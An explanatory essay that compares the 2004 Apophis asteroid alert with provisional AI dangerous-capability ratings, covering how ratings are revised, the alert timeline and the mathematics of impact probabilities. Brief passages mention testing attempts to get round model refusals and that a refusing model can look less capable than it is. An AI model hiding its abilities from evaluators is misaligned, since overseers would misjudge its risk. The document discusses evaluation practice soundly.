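# Publishing danger ratings that may later be revised: the 2004 Apophis alert and AI capability evaluations

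## What a hazard rating is, for asteroids and for AI models

In December 2004 astronomers calculated that a newly found asteroid, 2004 MN4, had about a 1 in 40 chance of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029. That put it at level 4 of 10 on the Torino scale, the public scale of asteroid danger. Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* lists this as the highest level any asteroid has reached. On 27 December two astronomers found the same object in archived images from March, and the longer record of its motion ruled out the 2029 impact. Binzel (2004) reported this in *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4* for a working group of the International Astronomical Union. The asteroid is now called Apophis, and in 2021 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) removed it from its list of possible impactors.

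The astronomers who published the rating expected it to change. In its notices that week, which SpaceRef reposted, JPL warned that the odds would probably change from day to day and that further tracking would very likely rule out the danger. Companies that build AI models now publish similar judgements about how far a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they too sometimes revise them within weeks. Both are *provisional ratings*, meaning published judgements of danger that the issuer expects to change as evidence arrives. If issuers wait for complete evidence, they keep a possible danger from people who could prepare for it, but if they publish early, they will have to lower many of their warnings publicly and may look careless for having given them.

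### From a few sightings to a number on a scale

Astronomers work out an asteroid's path around the Sun from telescope records of where it appeared in the sky at certain moments. JPL's *Frequently Asked Questions for Impact Risk Assessment* describes the procedure as a fit, in which a computer adjusts an ellipse until the asteroid's predicted positions match the observed ones. Every observation has a small error, so when all the observations come from a short period, many slightly different ellipses match them about equally well. Those ellipses stay close together over the observed days but move apart over the following years, so a tiny uncertainty about where the asteroid is now becomes a very large uncertainty about where it will be in 25 years.

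The *impact probability* is the chance, given the observations so far, that the asteroid hits the Earth on a stated date. JPL's monitoring software estimates it by simulating "virtual asteroids", each on an orbit the real one could be following. JPL's *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021) explains that the original program started each virtual asteroid from a slightly different point within the region where the real one could be, ran them all forward in time and looked for any that came near the Earth. The newer version draws thousands of starting points at random from the whole region. In the simplest calculation, if 270 out of 10,000 equally likely virtual asteroids hit the Earth, the impact probability would be 2.7 per cent. *Predicting the Earth encounters of (99942) Apophis* (Giorgini, Benner and colleagues, 2008) records that figure as the peak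 for 2004 MN4.

An asteroid's impact probability reflects what astronomers know about its path. Gravity almost completely determines that path, and the asteroid will either hit or miss. When astronomers add a sighting, they discard the orbits that no longer fit the observations, so the probability changes without any change to the asteroid's path.

Probability alone is a poor guide to danger, since a 1 per cent chance of a small impact and a 1 per cent chance of a global catastrophe call for different responses. The Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, combines the likelihood of an impact with the damage it would do into a whole number from 0 to 10. CNEOS, the JPL centre that computes asteroid hazards for NASA, describes the scale as mainly a tool for communicating with the public. The number leaves out how much time remains, so *The Torino Impact Hazard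 Scale*, the paper that presented the scale, recommended that astronomers always give the date of the encounter alongside the number. The official descriptions of levels 1 to 4 include a statement that new telescopic observations will probably lower the rating to 0.

### Testing what a model can help people do

The danger of an AI model lies in what it can do, or help a person do. Developers use *dangerous-capability evaluations* to test whether a model has abilities that could lead to severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual subjects of these tests: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI research that a model carries out by itself.

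The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers, a common kind of benchmark. One of these, WMDP, covers knowledge that could help someone plan a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A computer can run and score such a set quickly, but the Forum notes that the result often gives only partial insight into what a model can do. In an agent task, the model has tools and a goal and must take many steps on its own, for example to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The slowest and most expensive tests are trials with people. Researchers set two groups the same task, give only one of them the model, and measure how much better that group does. They need the comparison because a determined person could already find a good deal with a search engine.

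These tests show only what testers can get a model to do using prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts, a process called *elicitation*. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the elicitation was poor. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

Developers usually set *capability thresholds* in advance, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. A developer publishes its thresholds and the safeguards tied to them in a *safety framework*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research organisation that helped to originate the idea, counted twelve companies with such policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards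 before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Developers report the test results in a *system card*, a document published along with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on users' attempts to get round the model's refusals, on false statements, on whether the model obeys restrictions, and on the capabilities that the framework covers.

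To rate a model's danger, evaluators have to interpret test scores, such as those from two studies in biology. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those with only the internet. (Odds are successes divided by failures, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the group with the model would have.) In a separate trial, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and the researchers found that access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the sequence of steps.

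OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, requires that a model give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. No formula determines whether 4.7 counts as "meaningful". The written protocols suggest that a model can remove one obstacle, and the laboratory trial suggests that others remain, but someone has to judge how much the first obstacle was holding people back. They must also judge whether 153 participants were enough to reveal a modest effect, and how far a result from mid-2025 models applies to a much stronger successor. Two careful experts could read the same two studies and disagree about whether a model meets the threshold. The Forum acknowledges that it takes expert judgement and context to turn test evidence into a conclusion about risk.

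In a *precautionary classification*, the developer treats a model as past a threshold because tests could not rule that out, even though they did not prove it. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not exclude the "Critical" level for its model Astra, but gave no percentage. A capability rating of this kind differs in form from an asteroid rating because it places a model at or below a level of ability and gives neither the probability of a harmful event nor a date for one.

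### Five reasons why a rating may change

A *revision* is any published change to a rating, up or down, for whatever reason. An *all-clear* is an announcement that a danger once thought possible has gone. What a revision implies about the original rating depends on its cause, which is hard to tell from the change in the number alone, so five causes need separate names.

Astronomers most often revise a rating because of *new evidence* about the same object. Examples include the March 2004 images of 2004 MN4 and the telescope observations that cut the impact probability of another asteroid, 2024 YR4, from 2.8 per cent to 0.001 per cent in a week, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports. Neither asteroid changed course. For an AI model, new evidence means further tests, or better elicitation, on a model that the developer has not changed. New evidence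 can confirm a provisional rating as well as remove it. OpenAI ran additional evaluations after its precautionary announcement about Astra and concluded 25 days after the announcement, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the threshold.

A *corrected error* is different because the issuer had mishandled something. Apophis provides a case that few accounts of the alert mention. In January 2005 Giorgini and colleagues bounced radar signals off the asteroid and found it well away from its predicted position. The cause was a systematic error of 1.4 arcseconds in the positions that astronomers had measured from the March 2004 images, the same images that had ended the alert. Two other sources remeasured the images, and their results agreed with each other and with the radar. The corrected orbit brought the 2029 flyby 28,000 kilometres closer to the Earth, though it was still a clear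 miss. Statistics from the uncorrected orbit had given 99.99995 per cent confidence that the asteroid would not pass there, but that figure accounted only for random scatter in the measurements, not for a bias that several of them shared.

Testers will rate an AI model too low if it refuses to answer and they record that as inability. They may also rate it too high, because the test questions could have been in its training data. OpenAI worried about this when Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing software exploits, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities before settling the rating.

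With a *changed object*, the thing itself has changed since the issuer rated it. This hardly ever happens to asteroids over the period of an alert, and would normally take deliberate interference. Giorgini and colleagues calculated that altering the sunlight Apophis absorbed by 2 to 10 per cent in 2018 could have moved it six standard deviations from its expected path by 2036. AI developers routinely change their models by training them further and connecting them to new tools, and they may offer several configurations under one name. A rating of one version is therefore at best indirect evidence about another. OpenAI noted, for example, that its published cybersecurity scores for Astra came from a special-access version, not the one ordinary users would get.

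The fourth cause is *changed safeguards*. The model keeps its abilities, but the developer changes the protections around it, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by monitoring its use. The Forum reports that some safety frameworks require a second assessment of overall risk after the safeguards are in place. Readers can easily confuse this assessment with the capability rating. OpenAI rated Astra's capability as "Critical" and, in the same announcement, judged the remaining risk low enough for release. The Torino scale has no equivalent. An evacuation plan would save lives without changing an asteroid's rating, which depends only on the probability and energy of a collision.

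Finally, a *changed scale* alters what the levels mean. Astronomers revised the Torino scale in 2005 to communicate risk more clearly to the public, as Rayl (2005) reported. AI frameworks have changed more often and more deeply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the February 2026 version as a substantial update. According to METR, OpenAI once rated o1-preview "medium" risk because it could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. OpenAI has since reduced its levels to "High" and "Critical", as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, and "medium" has no counterpart. The tests used to assign the levels can change as well. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card's change log that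 it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

Of the five, only a corrected error makes a revision a *retraction*, meaning that the issuer revises the earlier rating because it rested on a mistake. In the other four cases, the earlier rating was sound for the evidence, object, safeguards and scale of its day, but one of those has since changed, so the rating is *superseded*. To tell the two apart, a reviewer can redo the rating using the evidence the issuer had at the time, handled correctly, and the scale then in force. If the result is the same, the original rating was superseded. If it differs in either direction, the issuer should retract the original.

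The test is hard to apply when both causes are present. Giorgini and colleagues mention that observers were both adding and correcting measurements in December 2004, so part of the daily movement in the odds may have come from corrected errors. The fall to zero did not, so the level 4 rating was superseded rather than retracted. The radar observations a month later are harder to classify because they were new evidence that also exposed an old error. The predicted flyby distance needed a retraction, but the 2029 all-clear remained correct, even though it had rested partly on the same faulty measurements.

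## The 2004 MN4 alert, from discovery to final all-clear

The March 2004 images were not the only faulty measurements of 2004 MN4. Roy Tucker, David Tholen and Fabrizio Bernardi discovered the asteroid on 19 June 2004 from Kitt Peak in Arizona, with an instrument that nobody had used to find asteroids before. They took three pictures that night and three the next, according to HeraldNet's *Asteroid a close call*, and then storm clouds and the moon stopped them. The camera's large mosaic of sensors had distorted the images and the recorded times were wrong. Chesley (2006), in *Potential impact detection for Near-Earth asteroids*, puts the resulting errors at almost 2 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and 2 arcseconds is roughly the apparent width of a coin two and a half kilometres away.)

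Errors of that size matter little once astronomers have years of other observations. But the observers lost this asteroid, so the six pictures were the only observations until December.

### Two ratings that nobody published

Gordon Garradd rediscovered the asteroid by chance on 18 December, from Siding Spring in Australia. Two days later the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid positions, circulated observations from three consecutive nights, and astronomers recognised the asteroid as the object seen in June.

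JPL and the universities of Pisa and Valladolid were each running software that checked new asteroids for possible impacts. JPL's system, which Chesley led, was called Sentry, and the universities' system was called CLOMON2. On 20 December the Pisa system gave a chance of a few in 10,000 that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 13 April 2029, enough for level 1 on the Torino scale. JPL's first run, which used less than two days of December observations, gave 2 in 10,000. The two results agreed reasonably well, but the June positions fitted the calculated orbit badly. After discussing this with JPL that afternoon, the Pisa group judged the result dubious and kept it off its public risk page. Chesley asked Tholen to look again at the June data and asked a group of observers for new positions.

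No observer answered on 21 December. Four new positions arrived the next day, along with Tholen's corrected measurements for the first June night. The corrected measurements fitted the orbit much better than the old ones, but the uncorrected measurements from the second night now fitted even worse. Using all the available data, the Pisa group calculated a Torino rating of 2, which no asteroid had reached before.

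The result also rated +0.72 on the *Palermo scale*, a technical, logarithmic scale that compares the chance of a possible impact with the background risk from all objects of that energy before the same date. Zero means the two are equal and +1 means the impact is ten times as likely, so +0.72 meant it was about five times as likely. The Pisa group consulted JPL and withheld this rating too, until Tholen could finish the second night.

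Tholen had corrected all the June measurements by 23 December. The new result was slightly lower, but still at Torino 2 and above zero on the Palermo scale. The two systems now agreed so closely that neither group could dismiss the possible impact. The groups posted the result on both websites at the same time, each with a note that the situation would change as new data arrived.

The Pisa group withheld information about the impact risk for three days in December 2004. This is hard to reconcile with a principle that its head, Milani, later set down in *Asteroid Impact Monitoring* (2006). He wrote that while observers are still trying to rule out an impact, the possibility must be "in full view of the public", partly to reassure people that nobody is withholding information about impact risk.

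The astronomers had a defensible reason to wait, because they had specific evidence that some of the measurements were bad. If those errors had created the apparent danger, a rating published on 20 December would have needed a retraction within days. They used the delay to find out whether this was the case, and waiting three days did the public almost no harm because the possible impact was more than 24 years away. The corrections hardly changed the result, and the rating published on 23 December was the same Torino 2 that the group had held back the day before.

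The wait may also have delayed new observations. Milani's second reason for publishing is that it tells astronomers which asteroids need observing, and the private request of 20 December had produced nothing by the following day. A few dozen observations reached the Pisa group on the evening of the day it published. Some would probably have come anyway, so it is unclear how much the publicity helped.

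### Christmas week

JPL's first notice, *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4 Reaches Highest Score To Date On Hazard Scale* (Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas, 2004), gave the odds of impact as "around 1 in 300". Morrison (2005), in *NEO News (01/27/05) MN4 & Deep Impact*, reports that the Pisa system put them at 1 in 170 on the same day. Both figures were well under 1 per cent, and both led to a Torino rating of 2. Chesley later recorded JPL's figure for that day as 0.4 per cent, or about 1 in 250, so the notice slightly understated the danger. The notice also gave a "very uncertain" best estimate that the asteroid would pass about 780,000 kilometres away, twice the distance of the Moon.

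On 24 December ten more observations raised JPL's estimate to 1.6 per cent, or about 1 in 60. The odds rose because the new data narrowed the range of places where the asteroid could be in 2029, and the Earth was still inside that range. For an object about 400 metres across, a chance above 1 per cent meant Torino 4. The Pisa group posted its own Torino 4 result at about eight that evening, Italian time. In an update to JPL's notice, Yeomans and his co-authors also wrote that there was a better than 98 per cent chance that new data would rule out an impact in 2029.

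By Christmas Day the odds of an impact were 1 in 45. Observations were arriving so fast that the Minor Planet Center issued four special circulars in two days. A few observatories had contributed so many observations that the astronomers had to decide how much weight to give each set. María Eugenia Sansaturio of the Valladolid group in Spain and Chesley in California worked out the weights by email over the holiday.

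The Pisa and Valladolid astronomers were also repairing their software. CLOMON2 contained a mistake in how it defined coordinates on the *target plane*, an imaginary surface through the Earth on which the program marks where each virtual asteroid would pass. The mistake affected results only when an asteroid was approaching unusually slowly and had an unusually high chance of impact. 2004 MN4 was the first case to combine the two. The astronomers ran CLOMON2 more than 20 times during the week of the alert, and each run normally took two or three hours. Sentry also had problems with this encounter, but nobody discovered them until late January.

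At 2 p.m. Italian time on 27 December, the Pisa system gave the highest odds it had ever produced, 1 in 38. JPL's estimate peaked at 1 in 37, which Discover's *What To Do Before the Asteroid Strikes* compares to the chance of hitting a given number at roulette. Chesley told the magazine that the researchers usually dealt with chances of one in a million, and added, "I didn't expect to see anything like it in my career".

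Meanwhile, several groups had been searching for the asteroid in images taken before its discovery. Finding it there, which is called *precovery*, would spare them months of waiting for new observations. Jeff Larsen and Anne Descour of the Spacewatch Observatory, near Tucson, found very faint traces of 2004 MN4 in images from 15 March 2004. They were lucky, since the asteroid was predicted to be much too faint to show up in those images. Scientists had expected to wait days or weeks for data good enough to lower the rating, according to the Space.com article *Whew! Asteroid Won't Hit Earth in 2029, Scientists Now Say*.

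The March images added 96 days to the record. The Pisa group began a new run at about eleven that night, and when it ended at 1:37 on 28 December, the results no longer included a possible impact in 2029. JPL announced the all-clear on 27 December, California time, in Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas (2004), *Possibility of an Earth Impact in 2029 Ruled Out*.

| Date (December 2004) | Calculated chance of impact in 2029 | Torino level | Published at the time? |
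|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 5,000 (JPL) | 1 | No |
| 22 | higher than on the 20th | 2 | No |
| 23 | 1 in 300 (JPL), 1 in 170 (Pisa) | 2 | Yes |
| 24 | 1 in 60 | 4 | Yes |
| 25 | 1 in 45 | 4 | Yes |
| 27, before the March images | 1 in 37 (JPL), 1 in 38 (Pisa) | 4 | Yes |
| 27, with the March images | none | 0 | Yes |

Few people outside astronomy followed the alert. Morrison recalls that the first postings, two days before Christmas, attracted little interest beyond specialists, although Robert Britt covered the story for Space.com on 24 and 25 December. On 26 December an earthquake and tsunami in the Indian Ocean killed more than 200,000 people, and science journalists turned to covering the disaster. The Space Review's *Sounding an alarm, cautiously* judged that it overshadowed both the alarm and the all-clear. A later case study for IAWN, the international network that coordinates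 asteroid warnings, calls the asteroid "a real concern" for a few days while the media were on holiday. The highest asteroid rating ever published is poor evidence of how the public reacts to such ratings, because most of the public never heard of it.

### A correct all-clear with the wrong margin

According to the orbit that ended the alert, the asteroid would pass about 10 Earth radii, or roughly 65,000 kilometres, from the centre of the Earth. Astronomy's *2004 MN4* (2004) predicted a miss of about 40,000 miles, which is the same distance. Morrison's newsletter gives 6 million kilometres, which is around ninety times too far. Chesley gives 10.1 Earth radii plus or minus 2.6, where 2.6 is three standard deviations. If all the measurement errors were random, the true distance therefore had a 99.7 per cent chance of lying between 7.5 and 12.7 radii.

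In late January 2005 the asteroid came within reach of the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. A telescope image gives only an asteroid's direction. With radar, the time an echo takes to return gives the distance, and the change in the signal's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the observer. Giorgini and colleagues had predicted the distance and speed from 506 telescope measurements. The frequency of the first echo, on 27 January, was 4.8 standard deviations from the prediction. Two days later they measured the distance and found the asteroid about 29 million kilometres away, 746 kilometres closer than predicted.

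The March positions did not fit the radar data, and the astronomers traced the mismatch to the 1.4-arcsecond bias in those positions. The new estimate of the 2029 distance was 5.6 Earth radii, plus or minus 1.6, which was 28,000 kilometres closer than before. If Chesley's limits of 2.6 radii represented three standard deviations, one standard deviation was about 0.87 radii. The correction of 4.4 radii was therefore about five standard deviations, which random errors would almost never produce.

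The small error in direction grew because it affected the calculated length of the asteroid's year, then about 323 days. The March positions strongly influenced that calculation because they were the oldest in the record. If the year is slightly longer or shorter, the asteroid arrives slightly late or early after one orbit, and the discrepancy builds up with each further orbit. 2004 MN4 makes about 28 orbits between March 2004 and April 2029.

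The astronomers had caught the errors in the June data on the first day because those positions visibly disagreed with the December ones. But the March positions fitted the orbit well despite their errors, so nobody asked for a remeasurement until the radar data arrived. They probably fitted well because there were only five or six of them, all from one night three months before any other observation, so the calculated orbit could change to match them without worsening its fit to the other data.

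The all-clear was sound. Later calculations showed that the January radar data would have ruled out a 2029 impact whatever weight the astronomers gave to the March positions. Radar measures an asteroid's distance and its speed along the line of sight. These measurements limit the orbit in ways that measurements of direction cannot, and they do not depend on how well anyone measured a faint smudge in an old image. Even the near limit of the radar-based estimate, 4 Earth radii from the planet's centre, is about 19,000 kilometres above the surface. If Larsen and Descour had never found the March images, radar would have ruled out the impact about a month later.

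During that month, however, the all-clear's published margin of error was too small. The bias was about half the distance between the predicted pass and the Earth. By the same rough arithmetic, a bias about twice as large in the same direction could have made a real collision look like a comfortable miss until the radar observations. Astronomers had good reason to believe the 2029 all-clear in December, but less reason than the published uncertainty implied.

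### The risk that remained for 2036

The new orbit put the asteroid's 2029 pass below the height of geosynchronous satellites. NASA's *Radar Observations Refine the Future Motion of Asteroid 2004 MN4* confirmed that a collision that year was ruled out and added that no later encounter this century was of concern. JPL had used almost the same words in the December all-clear, which TerraDaily's *Earth Impact In 2029 Ruled Out For Asteroid MN4* (2004) reprinted. Binzel's 30 December statement for the astronomers' working group was more exact, because it said that no later approach ranked above Torino 1, which allowed for the small chance of impact that remained.

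An impact in 2036 was possible because the 2029 pass will change the asteroid's orbit, by an amount that depends on exactly how close it comes to the Earth. If the Earth's gravity lengthened the asteroid's year to 426 days, the asteroid would complete six orbits while the Earth completed seven, and both would return to the same place in April 2036. For that to happen, the asteroid would have to pass through a small region of space in 2029, called a *keyhole*. Chesley calculated that the 2036 keyhole was 610 metres wide.

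The radar correction made the years after 2029 harder to predict. According to Giorgini and colleagues, it shrank the region where the asteroid might be just before the 2029 pass by 93 per cent, but the region just after it by only 43 per cent. A closer pass magnifies small differences in position because the Earth pulls harder on an asteroid at the near side of the region than on one at the far side. With the corrected orbit, the centre of the range of likely positions for April 2036 was only about twice as far from the Earth as the Moon is, and the impact probability was around 1 in 10,000.

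Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, thought this deserved action. As The Space Review reported in May 2005, he argued that a spacecraft could deflect the asteroid before 2029 by changing its speed by as little as a millionth of a metre per second, because it only had to miss the keyhole. After 2029, deflecting it would take a change of about 0.1 metres per second. Working backwards from the launch date, he concluded that governments would have to decide by about 2014. The asteroid would be out of view for much of the time until then, and even if it was heading for the keyhole, telescope observations alone would have raised the estimated odds to only about 1 in 140 by 2013. He therefore proposed considering a mission, costing about 300 million dollars, to place a radio transmitter on the asteroid so that astronomers could track it continuously.

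Chesley accepted much of the reasoning but favoured waiting. He estimated a 95 per cent chance that ordinary observations would rule out the 2036 threat by 2013. If they did not, there would still be time to deflect the asteroid. A spacecraft striking it could change its speed by 0.1 millimetres per second, which within about three years would move it 25 kilometres, some forty times the width of the keyhole. He recommended making each commitment as late as possible without losing the ability to prevent an impact. The two men differed mainly over how much to spend to learn sooner about an improbable danger. Events went as Chesley had predicted, but this is only weak evidence against Schweickart's position, because at odds of 1 in 10,000 a harmless outcome was nearly certain whichever of them was right.

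In August 2005 a further radar measurement ruled out a separate possible impact in 2035. Another in May 2006 lowered the chance of an impact in 2036 from 1 in 6,200 to 1 in 24,000, and telescope observations up to August brought it down to 1 in 45,000. That month Apophis, as the asteroid was now called, dropped from Torino 1 to 0, after four days at level 4 and then 20 months at level 1.

Giorgini and colleagues warned that even the figure of 1 in 45,000 was less reliable than it looked. The standard calculation left out several small forces, chiefly the effects of sunlight. Sunlight pushes on an asteroid directly, and the warmed surface gives off heat unevenly as the asteroid turns, which produces a weak, steady thrust called the *Yarkovsky effect*. Astronomers didn't yet know how Apophis was spinning, so they couldn't tell whether that thrust was speeding it up or slowing it down. Uncertainty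 about sunlight alone could change the predicted position in 2036 by 82 to 4,720 Earth radii. Astronomers using the standard model could therefore have declared an impact impossible when it was not.

*Apophis is less scary than it used to be* (Betts, 2009) reported that Chesley and his JPL colleague Paul Chodas had lowered the estimated chance of an impact in 2036 to 1 in 250,000. They used previously unanalysed observations that Tholen and his collaborators had made on 40 nights between 2004 and 2008. In January 2013, after new telescope and radar observations, NASA put the odds below one in a million and effectively ruled out an impact in 2036.

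A very small chance of an impact in 2068 remained. In 2020 Tholen and Davide Farnocchia of JPL measured the Yarkovsky effect on Apophis for the first time and found that it was shrinking the orbit's average radius by about 170 metres a year. In March 2021 astronomers at Goldstone in California and Green Bank in West Virginia bounced radar off the asteroid from 17 million kilometres away and measured its distance to within about 150 metres. According to NASA (2021), the measurements reduced the uncertainty in its 2029 position from hundreds of kilometres to a few, and ruled out any impact for at least 100 years. ESA's *Asteroid 99942 Apophis* records that the agency removed Apophis from its risk list on 26 March 2021, more than sixteen years after the all-clear for 2029.

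## Why an impact probability can rise before it falls to zero

The published odds for 2004 MN4 rose for four days, from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 37, and then fell to zero within a day. In early 2025 the odds for 2024 YR4 also rose and then collapsed. ESA wrote afterwards that an impact probability often rises at first and then drops rapidly to zero, and that this pattern is well understood. Astronomers still shouldn't publish zero at the start, even if they know the odds will probably follow this pattern. The reasons involve some geometry and a little probability theory.

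### A long line and a small target

After a few weeks of observations, astronomers usually know an asteroid's path much better than they know when it will reach a given point along it. A small error in the estimated length of its year makes the timing error grow with every orbit. By the date of a possible impact, the places where the asteroid could be form a long, narrow strip. If the Earth lies in that strip, it covers only a small part of it.

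New observations of an asteroid reduce the uncertainty about its path. While the Earth is still within the range of possible paths, it covers a growing share of that range, so the impact probability rises. ESA (2025) charted this for 2024 YR4, marking the best-fitting orbit at each update with a dot, the uncertainty with a line through the dot, and the Earth with a grey band 12,756 kilometres wide. On 18 February, when the probability reached 2.8 per cent, ESA gave this explanation and added that the probability would quickly drop to zero if the line shrank until the Earth was no longer on it. Within about three days, the probability had fallen to 1.4 and then 0.16 per cent.

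Monitoring programs estimate the probability of an impact by sampling possible orbits. JPL's current program, Sentry-II, draws 10,000 virtual asteroids and follows each for a hundred years (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021, *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*). Counting the hits works well for probabilities of a few per cent. An estimate of 2.7 per cent, for example, has a random error of about 0.16 percentage points. But if the true probability is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no hits.

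The older programs, Sentry and CLOMON2, spaced virtual asteroids along the line and interpolated between neighbours to find orbits that hit the Earth. Sentry-II starts from the virtual asteroids that come near the Earth. It adds an invented observation that puts the asteroid at the Earth on the date of the approach, then fits the orbit again. If an orbit hits the Earth and agrees with the real observations, the fit tends to move towards it. The program then samples heavily around that orbit and corrects the result for the extra sampling. Roa and colleagues calculated that the method finds 99 per cent of possible impacts whose probability is 3 in 10 million.

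### The rise and fall in one formula

A one-dimensional model reproduces the pattern. Let *d* be the distance from the asteroid's best-estimate position to the Earth, and let *s* be the standard deviation of that estimate. Let *w* be the Earth's effective width, which is somewhat more than its diameter because gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability density is highest at the best estimate and falls away on both sides. At distance *d* its height is exp(−d²/2s²) divided by s√(2π). The impact probability is the area under the curve across the width of the Earth. When *w* is small compared with *s*, the height barely changes over that width, so the area is roughly width times height:

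p = w/(s√(2π)) · exp(−d²/2s²)

Real programs do the same calculation in two dimensions. *Use of the Semilinear Method to predict the Impact Corridor on Ground* (Dimare, Del Vigna and colleagues, 2020) describes how CLOMON2 integrates a normal density over the Earth's cross-section on the target plane.

A smaller *s* raises the probability by making the curve taller, but lowers it by making the curve narrower, which leaves the Earth further out in the tail. The derivative of ln *p* with respect to *s* is −1/s + d²/s³, which is zero when s = d. The probability therefore peaks when the uncertainty equals the miss distance, at about 0.24 w/d. This peak is about 0.5 per cent for an asteroid that will pass 50 Earth widths away and about 4.8 per cent for one that will pass 5 widths away.

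The table compares that second asteroid, as its uncertainty shrinks, with one heading straight for the Earth. All distances are in Earth widths.

| Uncertainty (s) | Probability if d = 5 (a miss) | Probability if d = 0 (a direct hit) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 20% |

The two asteroids have almost the same impact probability for most of the rise. The probabilities clearly differ only when the uncertainty is about as small as the miss distance, and then they diverge quickly. When the uncertainty is one width, the first asteroid's chance of hitting Earth is a few in a million.

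The first row also shows that a low early probability is not evidence of a miss, because the observations may just be poor. Satellite operators have the same problem when they calculate whether two objects will collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, describe probability dilution, in which worse tracking data, past a certain point, lower the calculated probability of collision. If the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined radius, an operator will always calculate at least a 99.5 per cent chance of a miss, even when the satellites are on course to collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson conclude that operators should not use the probability as a direct measure of risk.

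Their objection is strongest when someone has to make a final decision with poor data, as a satellite operator may have to do a week before a close pass. It matters less when a possible asteroid impact is 25 years away, because astronomers can respond to a probability of 0.8 per cent by observing the asteroid again.

### Why a calibrated probability has no predictable trend

In the table, the best estimate stays fixed while the uncertainty shrinks. In practice both change, as the moving dot on ESA's chart shows. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reported that the last observations reduced the uncertainty and moved the range of possible positions farther from Earth.

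A shift in the best estimate matters most when the Earth is near the end of the line. In the model, moving the estimate from 5 widths to 4 triples the probability, from 0.9 to 2.7 per cent, when the uncertainty is 2 widths, but barely changes it when the uncertainty is 20. *NEOForCE* (2025), which describes another monitoring program, also notes that small changes in the best-fit orbit can make the probability fluctuate widely when the uncertainty region only grazes the Earth.

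Keeping *d* fixed also assumes that the asteroid will miss by five widths, which the astronomers do not know. Suppose that the best estimate is 5 widths from the Earth, the uncertainty is 50 widths and the probability of impact is 0.8 per cent. New observations will cut the uncertainty to 20 widths. They will also move the best estimate, typically by about 46 widths (the square root of 50² − 20²), and most moves of that size take it farther from the Earth. The probability has a 44 per cent chance of rising, to 2.0 per cent at most, and a 56 per cent chance of falling. The average of the possible new values is 0.8 per cent, the same as the current probability.

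If a probability is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 1 per cent chance happen 1 per cent of the time, today's value is the average of tomorrow's possible values. If astronomers expected tomorrow's figure to be higher on average, they would have reason to raise today's. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) cites the theorem that the successive probabilities of an event, each based on everything known at the time, always form a martingale.

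An invented example shows how this fits with the familiar rise and fall. Suppose that 64 asteroids each have a 1 in 64 chance of hitting the Earth, close to the odds for 2004 MN4 on Christmas Eve. The next observations rule out an impact for 32 of them and double the probability for the other 32. Each later round rules out half of the remaining asteroids and doubles the probability for the rest, until only one is left, which hits. The average probability for the original 64 stays at 1 in 64 throughout, because the increase for the one that hits offsets the decreases for the 63 that miss. For 31 of those 63, the probability rises before it falls to zero.

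If astronomers had published a probability of zero at the start, they would have been right about 63 asteroids and wrong about the one that would hit Earth, and they could not have identified that one from their observations at that stage. The example also suggests why the rise seems so regular. The 32 asteroids cleared by the first new observations would attract little attention, so people mostly remember cases in which the probability rose.

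Balch and colleagues' complaint is compatible with calibration. The complaint concerns the asteroids that will hit, nearly all of which start with a low impact probability. Calibration concerns all the asteroids given the same probability, and it means that 1 in 100 of those given a 1 per cent chance will hit.

### How far a probability is likely to climb

The same reasoning limits how often a small probability can become a large one. Suppose an asteroid's impact probability is now *p*, and let *q* be the chance that it ever reaches some higher level *c*. If it does, the chance of an impact is then at least *c*. The chance that the probability reaches *c* and the asteroid then hits is therefore at least *q* × *c*. This cannot be more than the total chance of an impact, *p*, so *q* is at most *p*/*c*.

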